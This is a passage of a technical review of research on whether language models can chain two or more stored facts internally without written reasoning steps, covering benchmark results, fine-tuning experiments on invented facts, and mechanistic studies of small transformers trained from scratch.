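| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |

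Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. On three-hop questions, Opus 4's 5 per cent may also be little better than chance, but Gemini's 18 per cent is well above it. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered only about a tenth of the two-hop questions correctly, so models had improved considerably by 2025.

The Gemini figures are less certain because Google offers no way to turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned if the service that relayed its replies left the reasoning out. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10 per cent. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that wrote out its steps should have managed those too. The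 unusual set-up could also have lowered the scores.

Scores also depend on how well known the facts are. When Greenblatt kept only facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31 to 52 per cent (both measured with filler tokens). Gemini's fell from 60 to 53 per cent.

### Separating recall from sequence

A two-hop question requires a model to recall one fact and then use it to recall a second. Greenblatt removed this dependence by asking for sums, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. These sums also require two facts, but the model can recall either one without the other.

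Without filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86.7 per cent of the two-fact sums correctly, nearly twice its score on two-hop questions. Opus 4.5 reached 85.7 per cent when the prompt repeated the question five times. Models were also better at adding longer lists of recalled numbers than at following chains with the same number of hops, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

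He then added a lookup that depended on the sum, asking for the name of the element with that atomic number. With filler tokens throughout, Opus 4.5's accuracy dropped from 85.7 to 7.3 per cent and Gemini's from 89 to 36 per cent. The facts to be added differed slightly between the two versions, but the size of the drop suggests that using a computed result to look up another fact is much harder than adding two recalled numbers.

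Parallel recall is hard for some models, however. Brauer and colleagues tested two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without filler tokens or written steps. DeepSeek answered 54 per cent of questions correctly when it had to add a recalled fact to a number in the prompt, but only 21 per cent when it had to recall both numbers. Kimi K2 scored 27 per cent when it had to recall both. The models did far better on a chain, such as naming the last letter of an Indian state's capital, where DeepSeek scored 61 per cent and Kimi K2 scored 69 per cent. The second step of that chain may be easier because it requires spelling the city's name rather than recalling a separate fact about the city. Difficulty therefore depends on more than the number of dependent steps.

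Greenblatt also tested multi-hop problems without requiring the model to recall facts. He put a table for each hop into the prompt, such as one listing the winner of a Nobel Prize in every possible year, so the model could follow the chain by finding matching entries. With the problem and the tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop problems correctly and scored above 75 per cent on four-hop problems.

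This result is hard to reconcile with explanation 2 as an account of failure at two hops, because Opus 4.5 had enough serial depth to follow three links when they were in the prompt. Recalled facts differ in being stored in the model's weights instead of the prompt, which points towards explanation 3. The comparison isn't perfect, because looking up a fact in the weights may take more layers than matching an entry in a table, and repeating the tables gives the model more positions at which to compute.

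Later models have gone beyond the four-hop limit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, answered several longer questions without producing any reasoning tokens. To answer one of them, the model must identify the inventor who gave his name to Belgrade's airport, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The inventor is Tesla again, and his surname has five letters, so the answer is boron. Astra was right in all 20 attempts. Its accuracy fell as the question described the earlier links instead of naming them:

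| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital along the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same again, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra was tested on four versions of a single question, with 20 or 50 attempts at each, so the percentages do not measure its general accuracy. But the results show that a model can now complete four dependent steps without writing anything. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, almost always failed on the versions that did not name Belgrade.

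### Where written steps help

Written steps help more with some kinds of question than others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answers from 110 papers. On average, CoT raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, accuracy was 56.8 per cent with CoT and 56.1 without it.

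Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, up to 95 per cent of the benefit from CoT came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the text or the model's output. They concluded that written steps mainly help a model calculate and manipulate symbols, rather than plan how to solve a problem.

One of their datasets, MuSiQue, consists of multi-hop questions, and CoT brought no overall improvement on it. This result is compatible with the 85-point benefit that Yang and colleagues found on SOCRATES, because the benchmarks differ in two ways. MuSiQue tests whether a model can combine evidence from several documents, and facts that are in the prompt are easier to chain directly, as Greenblatt's tables showed. MuSiQue also lacks the filter against shortcuts that makes SOCRATES so hard to answer directly.

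Newer models still gain from written steps on some multi-hop questions. For *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 questions that each combine four sub-questions. One example requires identifying who wrote the play *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw) and his country (Ireland), then calculating how many three-person committees seven candidates can form (35). Subtracting 35 from 1968 gives 1933, the year the Irish party Fine Gael was founded, and the answer is Fine Gael.

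| Model | Direct, multiple choice | CoT, multiple choice | Direct, exact answer | CoT, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 18 to 28 percentage points when the models chose from four options. When they had to produce the answer themselves, only Qwen3-Max gained much. Exact-answer scores count any difference in wording as an error, so they may understate the benefit.

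Direct accuracy is around 50 per cent on four-part questions but near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop chains. Much of the difference probably comes from how the four-part questions were designed. They have four answer options, so guessing gives 25 per cent, and their construction does not check whether the first entity and the answer share a document. The parts also do not always form a single chain. In the example, the model can count the committees without first working out Shaw's country.

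Every Omanic question also includes a mathematical step. Some of the benefit may come from doing that step in writing rather than from linking the facts, so the results do not contradict Sprague and colleagues.

### Why the gap does not identify its cause

The compositionality gap is measured on the assumption that a model that answers a single-hop question correctly can recall the fact whenever it needs it. *Composition Collapse* (2026) challenges this assumption because a model may answer a sub-question correctly once but be unable to reproduce the fact in a longer chain. The paper proposes testing each fact in several wordings first, and counting a failure as one of composition only if the model's knowledge is stable across them. Without that step, some of the measured gap comes from unreliable recall.

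Written reasoning also helps models recall single facts. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. These questions had no bridge entity to write down. The Omanic results show the same effect. When Gu and colleagues asked the last of the four sub-questions separately, with the earlier answers filled in, CoT raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 66 to 80 per cent. Some of CoT's benefit on multi-hop questions may therefore be unrelated to connecting the hops.

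Missing knowledge also limits the benefit. Gu and colleagues sorted their questions by how many of the four parts the models got wrong. CoT raised accuracy by 21.9 percentage points when the models knew every part, but not at all when they got three parts wrong. Writing out steps helped the models use facts they knew but did not supply missing ones. Without CoT, the models were only about 60 per cent accurate even when they knew every part, so imperfect knowledge does not explain the whole gap.

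Several explanations can fit the remaining failures equally well. Explanation 3 gives a rough estimate of what direct accuracy would be if facts sat in randomly ordered layers. A simpler model assumes that, whatever causes the failures, each hop after the first succeeds 46 per cent of the time, which is Gemini's two-hop score.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, measured | 46% | 18% | Near chance |
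| Estimate from layer order | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Estimate from a fixed success rate per hop | 46% | 21% | 10% |

The layer-order estimate is very close to Gemini's results, but it fits Opus 4 badly, since that model scored only 17 per cent on two-hop questions. The fixed rate is also fairly close for Gemini. A mismatch between the output and input forms of a fact (explanation 4) could produce such a rate if it made each further lookup fail about half the time. Explanation 6 could too, because Greenblatt chose facts that seldom appear together. Explanation 1 also remains possible, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the network never represented the bridge entity or represented it but could not use it.

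## Teaching pretrained models invented facts

Filters for natural facts can miss some shortcuts, so Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) pretrained models on facts about invented people. No earlier document can link the two ends of an invented chain, so the model cannot have memorised the answer or picked up a shortcut during pretraining. The researchers also control which facts appear together in the new documents. If they keep two facts in separate documents and the model still answers the two-hop question more often than chance, it must have combined the facts itself.

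Invented facts also make failures easier to interpret. The researchers can check that the model learned both facts and can combine them in writing, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether it can combine them without writing out the steps.

### Two invented facts learned separately

The first experiment uses 693 triplets of names, each giving a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For each triplet, the researchers wrote two single-hop questions and one two-hop question, which they answered both directly and step by step. They worded each of the resulting four question-answer pairs in 30 ways, so that the model would learn the fact and not just a sentence.

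The training data contained all four items for 450 of the triplets and only the single-hop questions for the other 243, whose two-hop questions served as the test. The model therefore saw 13,500 examples of two-hop questions answered directly, along with every fact it needed to answer the test questions the same way.

Balesni and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they had to answer directly.

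Accuracy could hide partial progress, since a model may learn to assign the right city a higher probability without ranking it first. The researchers therefore also tracked the loss for Llama and Qwen, where they could measure it. The loss is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. Throughout training, the loss on the correct cities was nearly identical to the loss on cities shuffled at random between the questions, so the models' direct answers contained almost no information about where Russ's spouse was born.

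Removing the step-by-step examples from the training data made Llama worse at answering step by step, but its direct answers stayed at chance, so the examples did not cause the failure. Too few layers is also an unlikely cause. GPT-4o had answered more than 80 per cent of the country questions in SOCRATES directly, so it probably has enough serial depth for two lookups.

### Putting the facts in the right order

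Another possible cause, under explanation 3, is that training stored Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than the one where Hay's name emerges. But if training stored facts in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so direct accuracy should still be around 50 per cent.

That estimate assumes a lookup takes up no layers. If each lookup instead occupies five consecutive layers of a 32-layer model, at a random position, the second lookup starts after the first has finished in 35 per cent of cases. With ten layers per lookup, the figure is 17 per cent. Extra copies of the facts would raise all these numbers. The models' near-zero accuracy is well below any of them.

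Balesni and colleagues also forced the model to store the facts in layers that matched the order in which a two-hop question uses them. They trained Llama in stages, first updating only layers 0 to 12 on facts about spouses, then only layers 12 to 24 on facts about birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions and repeated the three stages to limit forgetting. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

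Training in stages weakened the model's recall of single facts, so missing knowledge may explain some of the failures. But the model still answered some of the questions when it wrote out its reasoning, and it needed both facts to do so. Storage order therefore cannot be the only obstacle.

Explanation 4 is still possible in this set-up. During the second stage, layers 12 to 24 learned to respond to the vector that the lower layers produce from the written word "Hay". In a direct two-hop question, they receive whatever the lower layers have retrieved for "Russ's spouse". That vector arrives in time, but it may be quite different from the one produced from the written word.

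In another attempt, the researchers rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity internally. They took the vector *h* after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, and added a second term to the training loss:

L = L(language modelling) + c · L(auxiliary)

One version of the auxiliary term used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final output, and penalised the model unless the lens decoded *h* as "Hay". The other pulled *h* towards the embedding of "Hay". Neither raised direct accuracy above chance.

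This second result is less informative than the first. The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on the held-out ones, so the model had not learned to represent "Hay" at that point for questions outside its training set. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model that did represent the bridge entity there would have found the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues also point out that their auxiliary losses reward the model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it.

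### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Direct answers improved when the two facts appeared in the same training document. In one version of the third experiment, Balesni and colleagues always put the fact about Russ's marriage and the fact about Hay's birthplace together, and Llama then answered held-out two-hop questions directly at a rate above chance.

Explanation 6 predicts this result, but it is weak evidence of latent reasoning because, as the researchers acknowledge, the model may have learned a shortcut from Russ to Showing. Irrelevant details between the two facts, such as the couple's heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss was still lower than for random answers, unlike in the first experiment.

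In the other version, the researchers did no fine-tuning. They put the facts into the prompt, mixed at random with those of ten other triplets, and Llama again scored above chance. Putting the facts in the prompt avoids the problem of storage order. It also makes the input version of "Hay" available, because the word is in the text.

### One invented fact and one real one

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, introduced a semi-synthetic design where only one of the two facts is invented. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B on 20 facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. The model had already learned the language of Tokyo in pretraining. In a second dataset, where the invented fact came last, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had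 to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Memorisation cannot explain success in either case, because no document connects John Doe with Japanese or with the temple.

Feng and colleagues ranked the correct answer among the 20 possible ones by the probability the model gave it. A rank of 0 is perfect, and guessing would average about 9.5. They also repeated the training with some of the 32 layers frozen, so that the new facts could go only into the others:

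| Layers that could learn the new fact | Rank when the new fact is the first hop | Rank when the new fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the new fact perfectly wherever it was stored. But it could use the fact well as a first hop only if it was stored in the lower layers, and as a second hop only if it was stored in the upper layers. This supports the premise of explanation 3, that a fact's location determines how the model can use it. It also suggests that storage order is not usually the problem after ordinary fine-tuning, which put the facts in both the lower and upper layers.

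Ranks are a lenient measure, because a model can rank the right answer second and still give the wrong one. In their fourth experiment, Balesni and colleagues applied the design to a wider range of subjects and measured accuracy. They built 17 datasets, each with about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things. In one dataset, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and the two-hop questions ask for that language's creator or year of release. They trained Llama only on the invented facts, with no examples of two-hop questions.

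It recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions directly. The researchers call this definitive evidence that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning.

Some of that 20 per cent is guesswork, however. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used 18 sets of facts from the same benchmark and also tested the models before fine-tuning, when they had no information about the fictional people. Llama scored 8 per cent before fine-tuning and 17 per cent after it, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 9 per cent before and 11 per cent after. Llama's improvement is hard to explain without latent reasoning, but the ability is weak and may be almost absent in Qwen, a similar model.

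### The bridge entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues attribute the failures to the mismatch in explanation 4. The model learned "Hay" separately as an output and as an input, and training never required the output version to work as a starting point for the second lookup. This accounts for the first three experiments. Storing the facts in the correct order does not help if the vector has the wrong form in every layer, and the same models succeed when they write the name out because doing so avoids the mismatch.

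The hypothesis does not explain the fourth experiment as easily. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce "Scala" as an answer about Nadia, and the two-hop question then required it to use Scala as a starting point. If the hypothesis were right as stated, the model should have failed, as it did with Hay. Balesni and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning stores facts in a different form from pretraining, but noted that this alone would not explain why the model can combine one fact of each kind, and they left the difference unexplained.

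Familiarity with the bridge entity may be the reason. Scala appeared many times in pretraining, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, so the model's different internal representations of Scala may have become similar. Hay the person appeared in only two facts. Studies of small models trained from scratch are consistent with this explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, link successful chaining to consistent vectors for the same entity across contexts, and *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) links it to a model's ability to map the bridge entity's input to its output.

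Shi tested the mismatch directly by changing the form in which fine-tuning stores the bridge entity. The method first records the vector *e* that the original model has at a chosen layer when it reads the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Scala". During fine-tuning, an extra loss then pulls the vector *h* for "Nadia's favourite programming language", at the same layer, towards *e*:

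L(read) = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

A further term keeps the vectors for other people's favourites where they were. The training includes no two-hop questions. These are the direct scores on the semi-synthetic benchmark:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the embedding loss of Balesni and colleagues | 17% | 11% |
| With their logit-lens loss | 22% | 20% |
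| With Shi's loss | 49% | 41% |
| Ceiling: second question alone, with the real entity named | 67% | 66% |

The large improvement suggests that the models could already do the second lookup, but that ordinary fine-tuning had left the bridge entity in a form they could not use. It also helps explain why the earlier auxiliary losses failed. On another benchmark, which replaces true facts with false ones, Shi varied only the target vector, keeping the layer and the strength of the loss fixed. Across three models, accuracy was 62 to 71 per cent with the vector produced by reading the entity's name, 22 to 23 per cent with the entity's output vector, and 25 to 27 per cent with its raw input embedding. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 30 per cent.

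The contrast between output and input is therefore too simple, because the raw embedding is also an input. It enters at the bottom of the network, while higher layers are trained to use the vector that forms after many layers have processed the name.

Shi worked only with bridge entities that the models knew from pretraining. The method has nothing suitable to copy for an invented person such as Hay, because the original model does not associate that word with her. Shi's results show that a mismatch limits performance in the semi-synthetic case. They make the same cause plausible in the first experiment but do not establish it there.

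Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested an intermediate case, in which both facts were new to the model but the entities were real. One question asks which drug targets the proteins found in an embryo. Before fine-tuning, the models recalled at most about 6 per cent of such facts. After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts at a time, they recalled at least 97 per cent but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the chained questions directly. That is slightly better than the near-total failure with invented people, as expected if familiarity with the entities helps, although some of the correct answers may be guesses.

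They then copied the model's own vector for the subject of the question from one layer into another. This raised accuracy to between 18 and 54 per cent, counting a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. Trying every pair inflates the accuracy, but in a control on three Qwen models, vectors from unrelated questions raised it only to between 15 and 19 per cent, compared with 44 to 54 per cent for the subject's own vector. The useful vectors came from both early and late layers and worked best when inserted into the middle layers. Explanation 3 accounts for the vectors from late layers but not for those from early layers.

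### Do fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones?

If models handle fine-tuned facts differently from facts learned in pretraining, their failure to combine fine-tuned facts is weak evidence about the pretrained ones. Balesni and colleagues give one reason to think the two kinds of fact are similar. Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer when asked about B, and researchers have found this weakness, known as the reversal curse, after both pretraining and fine-tuning.

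For two-hop questions, however, there is a clear difference between original and new facts. On the benchmark of replaced facts, Shi compared the same chains before and after fine-tuning changed the first fact. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 54 per cent directly with its original knowledge, but only 30 per cent with the new fact. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the model may use shortcuts on the original chains and the old fact interferes with the new one.

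Facts learned in pretraining may be easier for a model to reason with because of the order in which they appear in the training data. Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each city and trained models on pairs of made-up statements. One statement linked a person to a city, such as Tokyo, with an invented verb, and the other linked the same person to that city's animal, the tiger, with a different invented verb. Models that learned the city statements first, or both kinds mixed together, could later work out the animals for new people from their cities. Models that learned all the animal statements first did much worse. The researchers think a model learns to use a stored fact when it is later trained on a consequence of that fact. Ordinary text provides many more chances for this than a small fine-tuning set.

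The training data in the first experiment did contain consequences, namely direct answers for 450 triplets, but the models still failed on the rest. In Feng and colleagues' test, the new people lived in the same cities as before, so the model had already practised the step from Tokyo to the tiger as a second hop. The models in the first experiment had never practised the step from Hay to Showing as a second hop, which may explain why they failed. Similarly, small transformers in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) seemed to memorise each fact twice in order to chain facts directly.

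Pretrained facts also differ in how usable they are. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent and taught models the animals for some places, without mentioning continents. A model taught that Paris goes with the crab should give the same answer for Munich if it can use the pretrained fact that both are in Europe. Across 70 relations of this kind and 11 models, success depended more on whether a simple linear classifier could read the original fact from the model's vector for the place than on how well the model recalled that fact. Success correlated with this linear readability at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and at 0.70 or higher after controls for recall and three other factors.

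Natural facts may also have a milder form of the same mismatch. Shi trained Qwen again on facts it had already learned, this time with the extra loss. On two-hop questions whose parts the model could answer separately, direct accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 per cent.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step in fine-tuning, can also affect the results. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo learned the new facts equally well at two learning rates but drew the right conclusions far less often at the higher one. Balesni and colleagues used that higher rate, 0.00001, for Llama in their first experiment and a much lower one in their fourth. They report that, in preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain why one experiment failed and the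 other succeeded.

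## Training transformers from scratch on chained facts

The results of fine-tuning experiments depend partly on what the model learned in pretraining, which researchers can rarely check. Some researchers avoid this problem by starting from random weights and writing all the training data themselves. Their networks are small, usually 8 to 12 layers, and the facts are arbitrary, but they know exactly which facts a network has seen and in which combinations.

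### Variables that never appear together

Prystawski and colleagues used this approach to test explanation 6, that written steps help when training has shown the facts only separately. They began with a theorem about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before it, and training shows only neighbouring variables together. The learner chooses the probabilities q that minimise

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

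H is the cross-entropy, which is higher when q predicts a distribution badly. The distribution p is the training data, and u gives every possible sequence the same probability. The second term therefore moves the learner's predictions towards equal probabilities wherever it has no data.

Suppose each variable in a chain A, B, C is 0 or 1, and B and C each copy the variable before them with probability 0.9. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The learner has never seen A and C together, so its direct estimate is 0.5, which is 0.32 too low. For neighbours, it averages the true probability with 0.5. If the true probability gets 80 per cent of the weight, the learner estimates the copying probability as 0.82 instead of 0.9. Estimating through B then gives 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70, which is only 0.12 too low. According to the theorem, going through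 the intermediate variables always reduces the bias in this setting.

The theorem does not show that a transformer would need the written steps. Its learner can choose any probabilities, so its estimate for A and C need not depend on its estimates for their neighbours. A transformer uses the same weights for all three estimates and might learn to combine them internally.

Prystawski and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 linked yes-or-no variables. Each training sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood. The researchers kept the two members of 25 strongly related pairs in separate samples, then asked the model to predict one member of a pair from the other.

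Predictions improved significantly when the model first wrote down values for the intermediate variables. Writing down values for the same number of irrelevant variables did not help, which counts against explanation 5 in this setting. Written steps also helped little when each training sample included nearly all the variables. The model's direct predictions were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that had appeared together in local samples.

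The models may have combined some facts without writing out the steps. A model that had learned nothing about a pair of variables would probably just estimate their overall frequencies. For the separated pairs, the models' direct estimates differed from those frequencies nearly as much as their estimates with steps did (mean squared differences of 0.115 and 0.134, respectively).

### Chaining that appears long after memorisation

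Facts are more clear-cut than probabilities because each has one right answer. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. Each fact links an entity to a random other entity through one of 200 relations. A two-hop question is three tokens ("Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" in the running example), and the network must produce the answer as the next token.

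Wang and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 single facts and on two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent appeared only as single facts, so the network was never trained to combine them.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on data with 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact. The model fitted more than 99 per cent of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly, even though they used only practised facts. Accuracy on these questions became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps, a kind of delayed generalisation known as grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

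The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts. With 18 questions per fact, the network answered 96.7 per cent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference.

Wang and colleagues explain the role of the ratio by counting what the network has to store. With 38,000 practised facts and 7.2 questions for each, memorising every fact and answer takes 311,600 items. A network that chains facts stores each fact at most twice, once as a first hop and once as a second, for a maximum of 76,000 items. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner.

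They also traced how the network answers after grokking. Layers up to 5 retrieve the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, and the layers above combine it with the second relation to retrieve the answer. Using the logit lens, they could read the bridge entity at layer 5 even while the network was still memorising. The change during the delay was in how strongly the layer 5 vector affected the answer. The network held the intermediate fact long before using it, contrary to explanation 1.

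The same circuit explains the failure with isolated facts. Nothing in training pushes a network to store a fact in its upper layers if that fact never serves as a second hop. The lower layers find the bridge entity, but the next fact is stored only in layers that the computation has already passed. This is a strict form of explanation 3.

Results from a second task, comparing two entities' ages, support this account. Here the network also generalised to isolated facts, although again only after grokking. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both ages in parallel and one copy of each fact is enough.

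### Why the second hop needs practice

A model could fail at either hop of a question that combines two isolated facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added questions that mix one practised and one isolated fact. Their network first memorised its training data, then learned to combine practised facts. Later, it learned to combine an isolated first fact with a practised second one. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop.

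Ye and colleagues then removed every training question that used certain facts as second hops. The network could no longer answer new questions that needed those facts as second hops, even though it had used them as first hops. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the sooner the network could use it as one.

Ye and colleagues also found that being able to read the bridge entity from the network's vectors did not predict whether the network could use it. During the memorisation stage, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity for 92 per cent of the practised first facts, but the network could answer hardly any new questions.

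Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why the two hops differ. They trained an 8-layer transformer for 3.5 million steps in a world like that of Wang and colleagues, then tested it on all four combinations of practised and isolated facts, labelled I and O in the test names.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Practised | Practised | Perfect |
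| Test-OI | Isolated | Practised | Above 80% |
| Test-IO | Practised | Isolated | Almost zero |
| Test-OO | Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero |

To study the first hop, the researchers used activation patching. They replaced the layer-5 vector that represents the bridge entity with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. In the running example, they would replace the vector for Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" with the vector for Lennon as the performer of "Jealous Guy". If the network represents Lennon the same way in both cases, it should still output "Yoko Ono".

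Early in training, the replacement usually produced a wrong answer. Replacements from practised facts began to produce correct answers as accuracy on Test-II rose, and replacements from isolated facts did so later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network depended on this vector. The first hop therefore seems to generalise because different facts come to produce the same vector for the same entity.

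In the second hop of a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a vector for Lennon and have to look up his spouse. But when the network is given "Lennon" and "spouse" and recalls a single fact, the lower layers retrieve Ono by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert her vector into an output token. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single facts therefore never teaches the upper layers to look facts up.

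They tested the argument by fitting a matrix W that predicts the final vector at the relation's position from the vector at layer ℓ:

h(final) ≈ W · h(ℓ)

For single facts, the fit from layer 5 onward was nearly perfect, as expected if the upper layers only convert an answer that is already there. For two-hop questions, the fit was much worse at layer 5, where the network still has to bring in the bridge entity from another position and combine it with the second relation.

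A good linear fit shows that the upper layers contribute little to recalling single facts, but not that the lookup depends on the lower layers. To test this, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in three layers at a time. When they blocked attention from the relation's position to the entity's position in layers 6 to 8, the network still recalled most single facts. When they blocked attention between the two relations' positions in the same layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Blocking attention in the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but not on two-hop questions.

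The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts those layers lacked, presented as pairs of internal vectors instead of tokens. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the network would keep its other abilities. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially after fewer than 8,000 further steps, although the training data contained no two-hop questions built from isolated facts.

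This training put the facts in both the right layers and the right form, so it does not separate explanation 3 from explanation 4. In an experiment that comes closer to separating them, the researchers fed the facts into the upper half of the network as ordinary token embeddings during training. Accuracy on Test-IO rose to nearly 100 per cent, but Test-OO reached only about 4 per cent and Test-OI fell to about 6 per cent. Putting facts into the upper layers was therefore enough when the first fact was practised. Zhang and colleagues think that the extra training also stopped isolated first facts from producing consistent vectors, in which case the form of the bridge entity matters too.

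### A repair that reuses the same layers

Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers removes the mismatch between them. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four, so the vectors pass through the same block twice. Anything the block learns about a fact on the first pass is available on the second. Wang and colleagues had tried the same change in 2024 and found that it let the network combine isolated facts, but only after much longer training.

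Zhang and colleagues tested looped versions of two transformer designs, in the symbolic world and on natural-language facts from Wikidata:

| Design and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbolic | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbolic | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

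The scores depend on the number of layers. For the 8-layer symbolic model, Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give lower figures of about 80 per cent on Test-OI and 60 per cent on Test-OO. A 4-layer version reached only about 10 per cent on Test-OO, and deeper models learned faster and more steadily.

Looping also changed how the network represents the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's internal vector at layer 5 with the layer-1 vector that forms when the network reads the entity's name. The cosine similarity of the two vectors was −0.003 after ordinary training and 0.81 after looped training, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The looped network therefore represents an entity retrieved in the first hop much as it represents one named in the prompt. Looping addresses explanations 3 and 4 together, so its success cannot show how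 much each contributes.

Writing down the bridge entity has the same effect without changing the architecture. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) trained transformers in the same kind of world, with and without the intermediate step in the training answers. Only the networks that learned to write the step could also combine isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100 per cent accuracy on Test-OO with this method, higher than any of their looped networks achieved.

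Training on more final answers may not be a substitute for training on written steps. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (2025) tested both approaches on several compound tasks. Models trained only on answers did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of problem but failed badly on new combinations, even with more than 10 million examples. Models trained on written steps generalised better, especially when the steps were smaller.

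### How much practice longer chains need

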